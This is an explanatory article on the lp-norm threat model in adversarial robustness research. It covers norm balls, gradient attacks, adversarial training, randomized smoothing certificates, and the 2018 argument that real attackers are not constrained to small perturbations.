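# The lp-norm threat model in adversarial robustness: tractability chosen over realism

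## Adversarial examples, threat models and norm balls

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give correct outputs on inputs designed to make it fail. Most research on it has studied image classifiers, and most of that research has assumed that an attacker may make only small changes to each image, as measured by a mathematical norm. Researchers call this assumption the lp-norm threat model.

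A classifier is a function C that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, x is a row of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the labels are words such as "cat" or "truck". Developers adjust the classifier's internal parameters, called weights, until its labels match those that people gave to a large set of example images, then test it on images kept out of training. Researchers in the field often use two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes. ImageNet has larger photographs, and researchers usually use a version with 1,000 classes.

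### The 2013 finding and its forerunners

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give it a different label. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), the team was trying to interpret what such networks learn and expected to see large changes to the background or the object's shape. The changes they found were almost invisible. A person would usually call the original and altered images the same picture, but the network labelled only the original correctly.

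*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts that the same altered image often fooled networks with different architectures or training data, and that much simpler classifiers were also vulnerable. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) later made Inception v3, an ImageNet network, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a step of 1 on a scale from 0 to 255.

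Szegedy and colleagues called their altered images adversarial examples. Many later papers use the term only for slightly altered versions of images that the model had classified correctly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines the term more broadly as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it resembles an earlier input.

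In the broader sense, adversarial examples are older than 2013. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, who makes changes only while the total penalty is less than the value of getting through. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many innocent-looking words a spammer would have to add to a message. Lowd and Meek trained two common kinds of filter on email labelled by Hotmail users, and found that adding a few dozen well-chosen words could get half of the blocked spam through.

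Researchers studying malicious software arrived at nearly the same mathematics as Szegedy's group in the same year. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) looked for the version of a malicious PDF file that a detector would rate as most harmless, subject to a maximum distance from the original file. They started from an attacker with a reason to evade detection, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had started from curiosity about how networks work.

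### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that claims about a defence without a threat model are often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An attacker without limits could flip bits in the network's weights or swap the picture for another, and no classifier could be expected to withstand that.

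An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, so that C(x′) ≠ y, where x′ is the altered input and y is the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns a particular wrong label t, so that C(x′) = t. In some applications, only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a virus writer gains when a detector passes the virus as harmless, but not when it flags a harmless program.

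A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and its defence. A black-box attacker knows neither, but may be able to submit inputs and observe the answers. In Lowd and Meek's spam experiment, a spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed 30 added words to get half of the blocked spam through, while one who had to guess from public collections of text needed up to 150. White-box access also allows an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box attacks with the same goal and the same permitted changes, but the converse does not hold.

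The lp-norm threat model is named for its rule on permitted actions, which lets the attacker make any change whose lp norm stays within a set limit. Other applications need different rules. An altered malicious program must still do its damage, and in the PDF setting an attacker could add content to a file but could not feasibly remove any. Gilmer and colleagues list several looser sets of rules, the loosest of which lets the attacker submit any input.

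A threat model that limits changes must also specify the input the attacker starts from. In research on image classifiers, the attacker usually receives a picture from a test set and must modify it. A spammer may likewise have one particular message to deliver, or may be free to write anything that gets past the filter.

The order of moves also matters. Dalvi and colleagues let the filter's designer train on untouched email, then let the spammer respond, then let the designer respond to the spammer. In most work on norm-limited attacks, the defender moves first and the attacker studies the finished model, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who had to commit to a method first would in effect produce a fixed stream of inputs, which the defender could sample and train on.

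Percentages measured under different threat models are not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that attack success rates can measure different risks, such as how often a hidden trigger produces the attacker's chosen output or how often a printed patch degrades a task. Comparing two defences against small changes therefore requires an exact definition of "small".

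### Norms, norm balls and budgets

Write the original image as x, the altered image as x′, and the change as v = x′ − x, a row of n numbers. The lp norm of the change is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Different values of p give different measures of size, and three are in common use:

- l2 is the ordinary straight-line length, √(v₁² + … + vₙ²).
- l∞ is the limit as p grows without bound, and equals the largest change to any one value, max |vᵢ|.
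- l0 is the number of values that changed at all. Strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves the count as it was, but the field treats it as one of the family.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, which is why limits often appear as fractions such as 8/255. Because a colour pixel has three values, an l0 limit can count either pixels or individual values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel counts once whether one or all three of its values change.

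A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε}.

The radius ε is the perturbation budget. The set of allowed perturbations is a round ball in n dimensions under l2 and a cube under l∞, because l∞ lets each value change by up to ε independently of the others. The altered image's values must also stay between 0 and 1 for it to remain a valid image.

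A CIFAR-10 image illustrates how much the choice of norm matters. It has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so n = 3,072. If an attacker moves every value up or down by 8/255, or about 0.031, the l2 length of the change is (8/255) × √3,072, about 1.74. If the attacker instead only turns one black pixel white, three values go from 0 to 1, and the l2 length is √3, about 1.73. The table also includes a change of 1/255 to every value.

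| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | Values changed (l0) | Length (l2) | Largest change (l∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1/255 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

The choice of norm affects which changes count as attacks. The white pixel and the faint 8/255 change to the whole picture are nearly equal in l2, but the white pixel is about 32 times larger in l∞ and about 1,000 times smaller in l0. An l∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows the faint change but not the white pixel. An l0 budget of three values does the opposite, and an l2 budget of 1.75 allows both.

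The norms constrain one another, since ‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n × ‖v‖∞ for any change v. A CIFAR-10 classifier that withstood every l2 change up to 1.74 would therefore also withstand every l∞ change up to 8/255. But robustness to every l∞ change up to 8/255 guarantees robustness only to l2 changes up to 0.031. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask attackers to keep to the norm that a defence names. If its designers claim robustness to l2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an l∞ size under 0.1 does not by itself refute the claim. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives an l2 length of about 5.5, far above the claimed limit. They think such an example may still be worth publishing, because it may show that the defence is of limited practical use.

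The meaning of an l2 budget also depends on the size of the image. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 12.2 in a 224 × 224 colour image, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, compared with 1.74 in a 32 × 32 one. An l2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the number of values in the image, whereas an l∞ budget sets the same limit on the change to each value at any image size.

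Researchers are still studying why such short distances are enough to change a label. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with random, untrained weights. They proved that, under some conditions on the network's shape, an adversarial example very probably exists at an l2 distance of the order of ‖x‖₂/√n. For a uniformly mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, ‖x‖₂ is about 27.7, so this distance is 0.5 up to a constant factor. Changing just one of the image's values from 0.5 to 0 would move it the same distance.

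### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Take m test images x₁, …, xₘ with true labels y₁, …, yₘ. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly:

clean accuracy = (number of i with C(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / m.

The corresponding worst-case quantity for a norm and a budget demands a correct label everywhere in the ball:

worst-case accuracy = (number of i with C(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in B(xᵢ, ε)) / m.

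Worst-case accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because each ball contains the unaltered image. Theorists often use a smoother version called robust risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) defines it as the expected value of the largest loss within the ball, where loss measures how wrong an output is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, robust risk is the expected share of images on which an ideal attacker would succeed, or one minus worst-case accuracy.

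Nobody can find the worst case by checking every image in the ball. With a budget of 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, so the ball around one CIFAR-10 image holds up to 17^3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Random sampling does not help much either. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Researchers therefore run attacks, which are directed searches through the ball for an error. They report robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. If a classifier labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and the attack finds adversarial examples for 4,000 of those, clean accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 50%.

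Robust accuracy in this sense is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better search might find more errors. The gap can be very large. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the class probabilities produced by a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three attacks, one each for l0, l2 and l∞, and found adversarial examples for every image they tried. Certificates give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction, so it holds against any attack within that radius. Certificates are often conservative, so a model may be robust at a radius where the proof fails.

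Neither accuracy measures how the classifier performs at other budgets. One can instead measure the distance from each image to the nearest misclassified input and average those distances over the test set, or plot robust accuracy against ε. The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε is zero and falls as the budget grows. Biggio and Roli recommend the curve because the classifier with better clean accuracy may have lower robust accuracy at larger budgets. They show such curves for the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that had to recognise 28 objects such as cups and detergent bottles. A defence that rejected unusual-looking inputs helped against small l2 changes but caused some extra errors on unaltered images. It stopped helping as the changes grew, even though the altered pictures still looked nothing like the objects the system classified them as.

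## Why norm balls are convenient, and whether that made them the standard

A norm, a budget and a set of labelled images make a complete research problem. Researchers can state the goal in one line, train models for it, score the models by computer and compare the scores. The more easily they can do these things, the more tractable the problem is. Norm balls help in five ways, some available by 2014 and others only in 2017 or 2019. These dates matter for judging whether convenience made norm balls the standard or only helped keep them the standard.

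### Free labels

Researchers can count an output as an error only if they know the right answer, and for an arbitrary picture that means asking a person. Goodfellow (2018), who co-wrote the 2013 and 2014 papers on adversarial examples, notes in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that having people label every attack image would be slow and expensive. A small enough norm ball avoids this because every picture in it shows the same thing as the picture at its centre, so the label a person gave that picture applies to them all. Researchers call this label propagation.

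The saving is large because adversarial training alters every training image again on each pass through the dataset. For CIFAR-10, that means 50,000 altered images per pass.

On this reading, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, whether or not the perturbation is visible. Goodfellow wants a larger ball because it tests the classifier on more of the possible inputs. The largest such ε depends on the norm. His example uses MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Excluding the 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest digits with different labels are 2.83 apart in l2 and 0.76 apart in l∞. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 recognisable but has an l2 length of 4.8. An l2 ball large enough to include this noise could therefore include a different digit, whereas an l∞ ball of radius 0.3 includes the noise but no digit from the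 collection with another label.

The lp threat model assumes that every image in the ball has the same label as the original, which fails if the ball is too large. With an l∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can label them all correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an earlier paper had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. That score was possible only because the attack used to measure it was too weak.

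### Attacks by gradient

The first method of finding adversarial examples was slow. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the l2 size of the change to the input and the network's loss for a chosen wrong label. They repeated the search with different weightings until they found the smallest change that produced that label.

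*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* replaced the search with a formula. Let L(x, y) be the loss on image x with true label y, and let g be its gradient, the row of n numbers that gives the rate at which the loss rises as each value of the image increases. A network can compute g in one backward pass, the same operation that ordinary training uses. For a small change v,

L(x + v, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ.

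The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible while no |vᵢ| exceeds ε. Each term depends on only one value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The term gᵢvᵢ is largest when vᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best change is therefore

v = ε × sign(g),

and the loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), or ε‖g‖₁. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* calls this the fast gradient sign method.

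The same reasoning works for other norms. The dual of a norm is the largest value of g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ when v has size 1 in the original norm. The dual of l∞ is l1, the sum of absolute values, and l2 is its own dual. An attacker with an l2 budget should therefore choose v = εg/‖g‖₂, which points in the direction of g and gains about ε‖g‖₂.

For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact. It computes a score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. The gradient of the score is w, so an l∞ attacker can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 weights with an average absolute value of 0.01. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can shift the score by (8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. This shift is enough to reverse the label of any image whose score is within 0.96 of zero.

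Random changes of the same size do much less, because most of them cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin flip decides the direction of each 8/255 change, the typical shift in the score is only 0.017. The gap grows with the number of values in the image. This is the core of the 2014 paper's explanation for adversarial examples, which is that many tiny changes can add up to a large one if they all push the same way. The paper also tested training on random noise as a defence. A network trained this way still misclassified 86.2% of MNIST images altered by the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without it.

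Real networks are not linear, so one large step may miss errors elsewhere in the ball. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point in the ball around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the result lies outside the ball, move it to the nearest point inside. Also keep every value between 0 and 1.
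5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Run the whole procedure again from other starting points if time allows, and keep any error found.

The fourth step, the projection, is easy because the allowed set is a norm ball. Under l∞, the attacker resets any value that has moved more than ε to the edge of its range. Under l2, if the whole change is longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it to length ε. There is no such formula for projecting onto the set of all pictures that a person would still call a cat.

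Projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, since the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that the search was "tractable after all", at least for attackers who rely on gradients, but accepted that there might be a few much higher maxima that such attackers rarely find.

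In some simple settings, theorists can prove that following the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example. Daniely and Mehalel give the distance at which adversarial examples exist for random convolutional networks, and prove that a single gradient step reaches one with probability at least 0.95. A simplified version of their argument follows the gradient continuously. Suppose that, at the original input, the network's output is at most a in size and its gradient has length at least C, and that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within an l2 distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length then stays at least 2C/3 within that distance. Following it that far, in the direction that pushes the output toward the opposite sign, changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the label flips. Most of the proof shows that random networks very probably meet these three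 conditions.

### Training as a min-max problem

A definite set of allowed changes also gives the defender something to optimise. Write θ for the network's weights and S for the allowed changes. Mądry and colleagues state the defender's problem as

min over θ of E[ max over v in S of L(θ, x + v, y) ],

where E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacker's results. If the worst-case loss is small enough on an image, no allowed change to it can produce an error, whatever method the attacker uses.

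Adversarial training solves this approximately. At each step, the trainer attacks each image in a batch using the network's current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update under certain smoothness conditions, because the gradient at the attacker's best point then gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Modern networks do not meet these conditions exactly, and projected gradient descent finds only an approximate best point, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

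Training against a weak attack is not enough to make a network robust to stronger ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* trained on an equal mixture of clean images and images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which cut the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that, at large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way could learn to recognise the narrow set of changes that the one-step attack produces, and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. They therefore trained against projected gradient descent, using seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Each training update then takes roughly eight times as much computation. They also needed larger networks, because some small ones assigned every image to the same class.

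The table gives their networks' accuracy on unaltered images and against two white-box attacks. The last column uses the strongest projected gradient descent setting they report.

| Test set and l∞ budget | Unaltered images | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The same CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. The CIFAR-10 result was much weaker than the MNIST one, and Mądry and colleagues called it "still far from satisfactory".

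### Certificates from random noise

Norm balls also make certificates possible. One of the simplest methods, randomized smoothing, works with a network of any size or design.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with an ordinary classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each value receives an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If f returns the winning class with probability p, where p is above one half, then g's answer stays the same for every change with an l2 length below

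R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

Suppose the attacker shifts the image by v. The proof considers all classifiers that return the winning class with probability p around the original image, and finds the one whose probability of returning that class falls most after the shift. This classifier splits the space with a flat boundary at right angles to v, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the shift, it returns the winning class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖₂/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 leaves a probability of at least 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers the worst case to one half, where the answer could change.

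With more than two classes, the general formula also uses the probability of the runner-up. As *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains, that probability cannot exceed 1 − p, and substituting this limit gives the simpler formula above. In practice, nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit from random samples. Their certificates therefore hold with very high probability rather than with certainty.

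On ImageNet, they certified 49% of test images as both correctly classified and robust to l2 changes of up to 0.5, with a classifier that was 67% accurate on unaltered images. At a radius of 3, they could certify only 12%, with a classifier that used more noise and was 44% accurate on unaltered images. These radii are small, since an l2 change of 1 can alter 100 pixel values by only about 25 levels each on the 0-to-255 scale.

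The certificate depends heavily on l2 geometry. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so the guarantee does too. Cohen and colleagues prove that, if p is all one knows about f, the largest region that can be certified is an l2 ball. For a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness to l∞ changes of only about 3/255. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that looks for certificates with other shapes.

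### One score, and the limit on computing it

Once researchers agree on a test set, a norm and a budget, they can compare all models by robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues used this measure in a public challenge, releasing their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and inviting others to lower the scores. Attackers could take part without special access to any real system, and anyone could check an entry by measuring how much the images had been changed and running the network on them.

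But the score depends on the attack. In the table above, the CIFAR-10 network loses more than ten percentage points when the attack changes from one step to many. Computing worst-case accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, which means no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Finding such a method would also give fast methods for a very large class of other hard problems.

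In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove the hardness of verifying networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Once each unit is fixed in one of these two states, the network reduces to a linear function, which is easy to check. But k units have up to 2^k combinations of states, which for 300 units is about 2 × 10^90. Their verification program, also called Reluplex, avoids examining most of these combinations. It proved properties of networks with 300 ReLU units that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. According to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked by 2019 on networks with more than about 100,000 units.

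Approximate answers are also hard to compute. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard even to estimate the maximum output of a ReLU network to within any fixed factor. The same is true of computing the greatest rate at which the output can change per unit of lp distance, which some other certificates rely on. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that randomly perturbing a network's weights does not make exact verification easy. It also shows that requiring a guarantee for a whole range of possible weights makes the problem strictly harder.

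These results concern the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to check. For large networks, though, researchers have to rely on attacks and certificates. The norm ball makes robustness easy to define and to optimise approximately, but not to measure exactly. Gilmer and colleagues connect this difficulty to the field's repeated reports of high scores for defences that others later broke.

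### How the norm ball spread, 2013–2017

Szegedy and colleagues set no fixed limit on the size of a change, and gave no argument for preferring l2 to other norms. They looked at small changes because researchers had assumed that a network which performs well on new images would treat very similar images alike, and tiny changes "do not normally change the underlying class". Their result contradicted that assumption, and they closed by asking how a network that generalises so well can fail on near copies of images it gets right. They also tried to improve ordinary accuracy by mixing adversarial examples into training, which brought a small MNIST network's error rate below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard method of limiting the size of the weights. They did not discuss anyone who might want to attack a network.

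*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fixed l∞ budget in 2014 and justified it by the limited precision of cameras and image files. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should ignore differences of that size. But the MNIST experiments used ε = 0.25, about 64 times as large. The reason given in a footnote is that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank and people can still read the altered digits, which is an argument that the label survives. Elsewhere, the paper compares adversarial training to asking for labels on new points, except that a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the person.

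Much of the 2014 paper is about explaining adversarial examples and improving ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training reduced one network's error on unaltered MNIST digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. This training needed a fast way to generate adversarial examples, because the earlier search took too much computation to repeat throughout training.

Two years later, Carlini and Wagner needed to decide what counted as a small change when they tested defensive distillation. They relied on earlier work suggesting that lp norms reasonably approximate the distance people perceive between images. They also wrote that no such measure was perfect and that finding a good one was an important problem for the future. They chose l0, l2 and l∞ because most existing work used one of the three, and because defensive distillation was claimed to be secure under two of them.

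Mądry and colleagues likewise said they chose the set of allowed changes to capture "perceptual similarity between images". They described the l∞ ball as a natural notion that others had recently studied, and left broader notions to later research. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could infer the standard rules of the lp-norm threat model from well over fifty papers on defences.

### Whether convenience was the cause

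The most direct evidence for convenience comes from 2018, when Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote that lp adversarial examples were intended in the 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, in the hope that its solution would carry over to other problems. In a lecture the previous month, Goodfellow called norm balls a "toy game", compared them to the fruit flies that geneticists study, and said that norms are convenient to implement and to analyse mathematically.

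This is good but not conclusive evidence of one person's intentions. Goodfellow was one of the 2014 paper's three authors, and he was looking back four years later, when he was urging the field to study more realistic attacks. The 2014 paper does not call the problem a toy, and the first reason it gives is sensor precision. But its remark about copying labels from nearby points supports the later account, because it shows that the authors already saw label propagation as part of the method.

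The dates suggest that the conveniences mattered at different stages. Label propagation and one-step attacks were available in 2014, early enough to influence the choice of the norm ball. Effective adversarial training came later. Earlier researchers had considered the inner maximisation too hard and used linear approximations instead, and Mądry's group presented its tractability as a surprise. By the time randomized smoothing worked on ImageNet, dozens of papers had already adopted the standard rules. These later successes cannot explain why researchers started working on norm balls, though they could have encouraged them to continue.

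Ease of attack also does not explain the choice of l∞ over l2, since both norms give a one-line formula for the best change. Label propagation explains it better, because l∞ allows larger changes before a digit turns into another digit. But the comparison of digits that supports this comes from the 2018 lecture, and the 2014 paper does not use it to choose between the norms.

Surprise probably explains why so many people became interested in small changes to images, but it explains the standard rules less well. Goodfellow recalls that, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few researchers cared about contrived ones. When networks began to match people on some benchmarks, their failures on seemingly identical pictures became surprising. Yet changes at the MNIST budget of 0.3 are plainly visible, and Gilmer and colleagues observe that the changes in more recent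 papers were usually large enough to see. Surprise was also not the reason for the distance limit in the 2013 work on malicious PDF files.

The belief that norms approximate perception has the clearest support in the papers, because Carlini and Wagner and Mądry's group both give it as a reason, though both treat it as provisional. Goodfellow rejects it outright as an account of the original purpose, and calls the idea that changes should be imperceptible a common misconception. The justification seems to have changed as new groups adopted the norm ball, while the mathematics stayed the same. This is consistent with later researchers adopting the norm ball mainly because it was available and worked, and then giving the most natural reason for it. It is also consistent with their sincerely believing that norms tracked perception, and they might have chosen something else if they hadn't believed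 this.

Scientific interest in generalisation was clearly the motive in 2013 and a large part of it in 2014. It still sustains work on norm balls, and Zhao's 2026 monograph on the theory of deep learning has separate sections on robust optimisation, certified defences and randomized smoothing. However, Gilmer and colleagues note that many of the papers with scientific rather than security motives did not report a robustness score. Interest in generalisation can therefore explain why people studied small changes, but it explains less well why robust accuracy became the way to rank defences. A more likely cause is that readers needed a score to compare each new defence with earlier ones. Carlini and Wagner say they chose their norms partly because others had.

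The record supports the limited claim that convenience helped to shape the problem in 2014 and that the wish for comparable results helped to spread it from 2016 at the latest. Published work cannot show how much each motive influenced the fifty or more papers that followed, because a researcher who believed that l∞ distance matched human vision would have run the same experiment, with the same budget, as one who only wanted a number to compare with Mądry's 45.8%. Separating the motives would require the researchers' own accounts, or a rival threat model that was equally convenient and available at the same time.

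## The 2018 argument that real attackers are not so constrained

In July 2018, five researchers at Google Brain and Princeton questioned whether work on norm balls had much to do with security. Gilmer and colleagues had no objection to studying small changes for their own sake. Their targets were papers that claimed to make deployed systems safer, but considered only an attacker who starts from a random test image and stays inside a norm ball. Their case, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, rests on six premises:

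1. A defence that claims to improve security needs a plausible attacker, with at least one real system as an example.
2. No compelling real case requires a change that people cannot detect.
3. In the examples that defence papers usually give, attackers have easier options than a small perturbation.
4. lp distance is a poor measure of what people notice.
5. An attacker who can try several inputs may not need to alter any of them, because classifiers make ordinary mistakes.
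6. Success inside a norm ball does not carry over to other attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should either study a wider range of attackers or give a reason other than security for studying small perturbations. They say that the standard rules would lack a strong security motivation even if small norms matched human perception perfectly, so their argument does not depend on how closely the two match.

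### Five kinds of attacker

The paper sorts attackers by whether they can choose the starting point and by what the input they submit must look like to a person.

- An attacker limited to indistinguishable perturbations receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect, even with the original for comparison.
- An attacker limited to content-preserving perturbations also receives an input, but may change it visibly as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, has to get past software that looks for copyrighted video. The viewers are on the attacker's side, and will put up with odd cropping or a wide border.
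- An attacker limited to non-suspicious inputs may submit anything that seems genuine to a person. Suppose a building's cameras look for the faces of a banned group, and the group wants to get any one member past the cameras and the guards. Any disguise will do if the result looks like a real person with a mostly uncovered face.
- A content-constrained attacker may build an input from scratch, but it must carry some payload. A spammer's message, for example, must deliver the advertisement.
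- An unconstrained attacker may submit anything. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has nobody to deceive except the phone.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would have to make their changes invisible, and were "unable to find a compelling example". They accept that attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, because a subtle attack is easier to deny and can continue for longer. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one, or by starting from a different input.

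The 2018 argument rests on an unsuccessful search, so one good counterexample could overturn it. The paper calls its scenarios sketches, and some need extra assumptions. In one, a television advertisement contains a hidden command for a voice assistant. The sound needs to seem innocent only if someone is in the room and the device does not confirm the command aloud.

### Easier attacks in the usual examples

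Defence papers often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a commentary on their paper, suggests hanging a fake tree branch in front of the sign.

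Signs also blow over in the wind, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them, so designers of self-driving cars already have to plan for missing and misleading signs. It is not obvious that they should accept more errors on ordinary signs to gain robustness to subtle changes. Carlini and colleagues add in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Still, a road crew would probably replace a fallen sign sooner than one with a few odd marks, so an attacker who wants the attack to last has some reason to make it subtle.

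The malware example supports the critics more strongly, because malware authors exist and have well-known options. Two defence papers had assumed an attacker who starts with a random malicious program and changes only a few of the features the detector extracts. Real malware authors can rewrite their code in any way that keeps it working, and some viruses already encrypt their contents and vary the routine that decrypts them. Carlini (2021) wrote in slides about attacking real systems that, for malware, "Lp perturbations don't matter".

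For face recognition, the usual example comes from Sharif and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that patterned glasses frames could make a system mistake the wearer for someone else, such as a person authorised to enter a building. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an intruder would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise, which could also fool a human guard. A guard who compared an intruder in the glasses with the photograph that the system returns would see that the faces don't match. This argument depends on costs that the paper does not estimate. Glasses are much cheaper than a convincing mask, and some entrances have no attentive guard. At those entrances, though, the intruder only has to avoid looking suspicious, which is still a looser limit than a norm ball.

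In two further examples, a person is likely to check the machine's reading. A driver might alter a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it, but whoever wrongly receives the ticket can challenge it, and someone will then look at the photograph. A glare-producing spray or mud would defeat the reviewer too. A forger might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who looks at the stored image will see the mismatch and reverse the payment.

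### The test set attack

In a test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed was vulnerable to this, because every one made some errors on unaltered images. They cite eleven papers, including the one by Mądry's group, on defences that increased this error rate and so made the attack easier.

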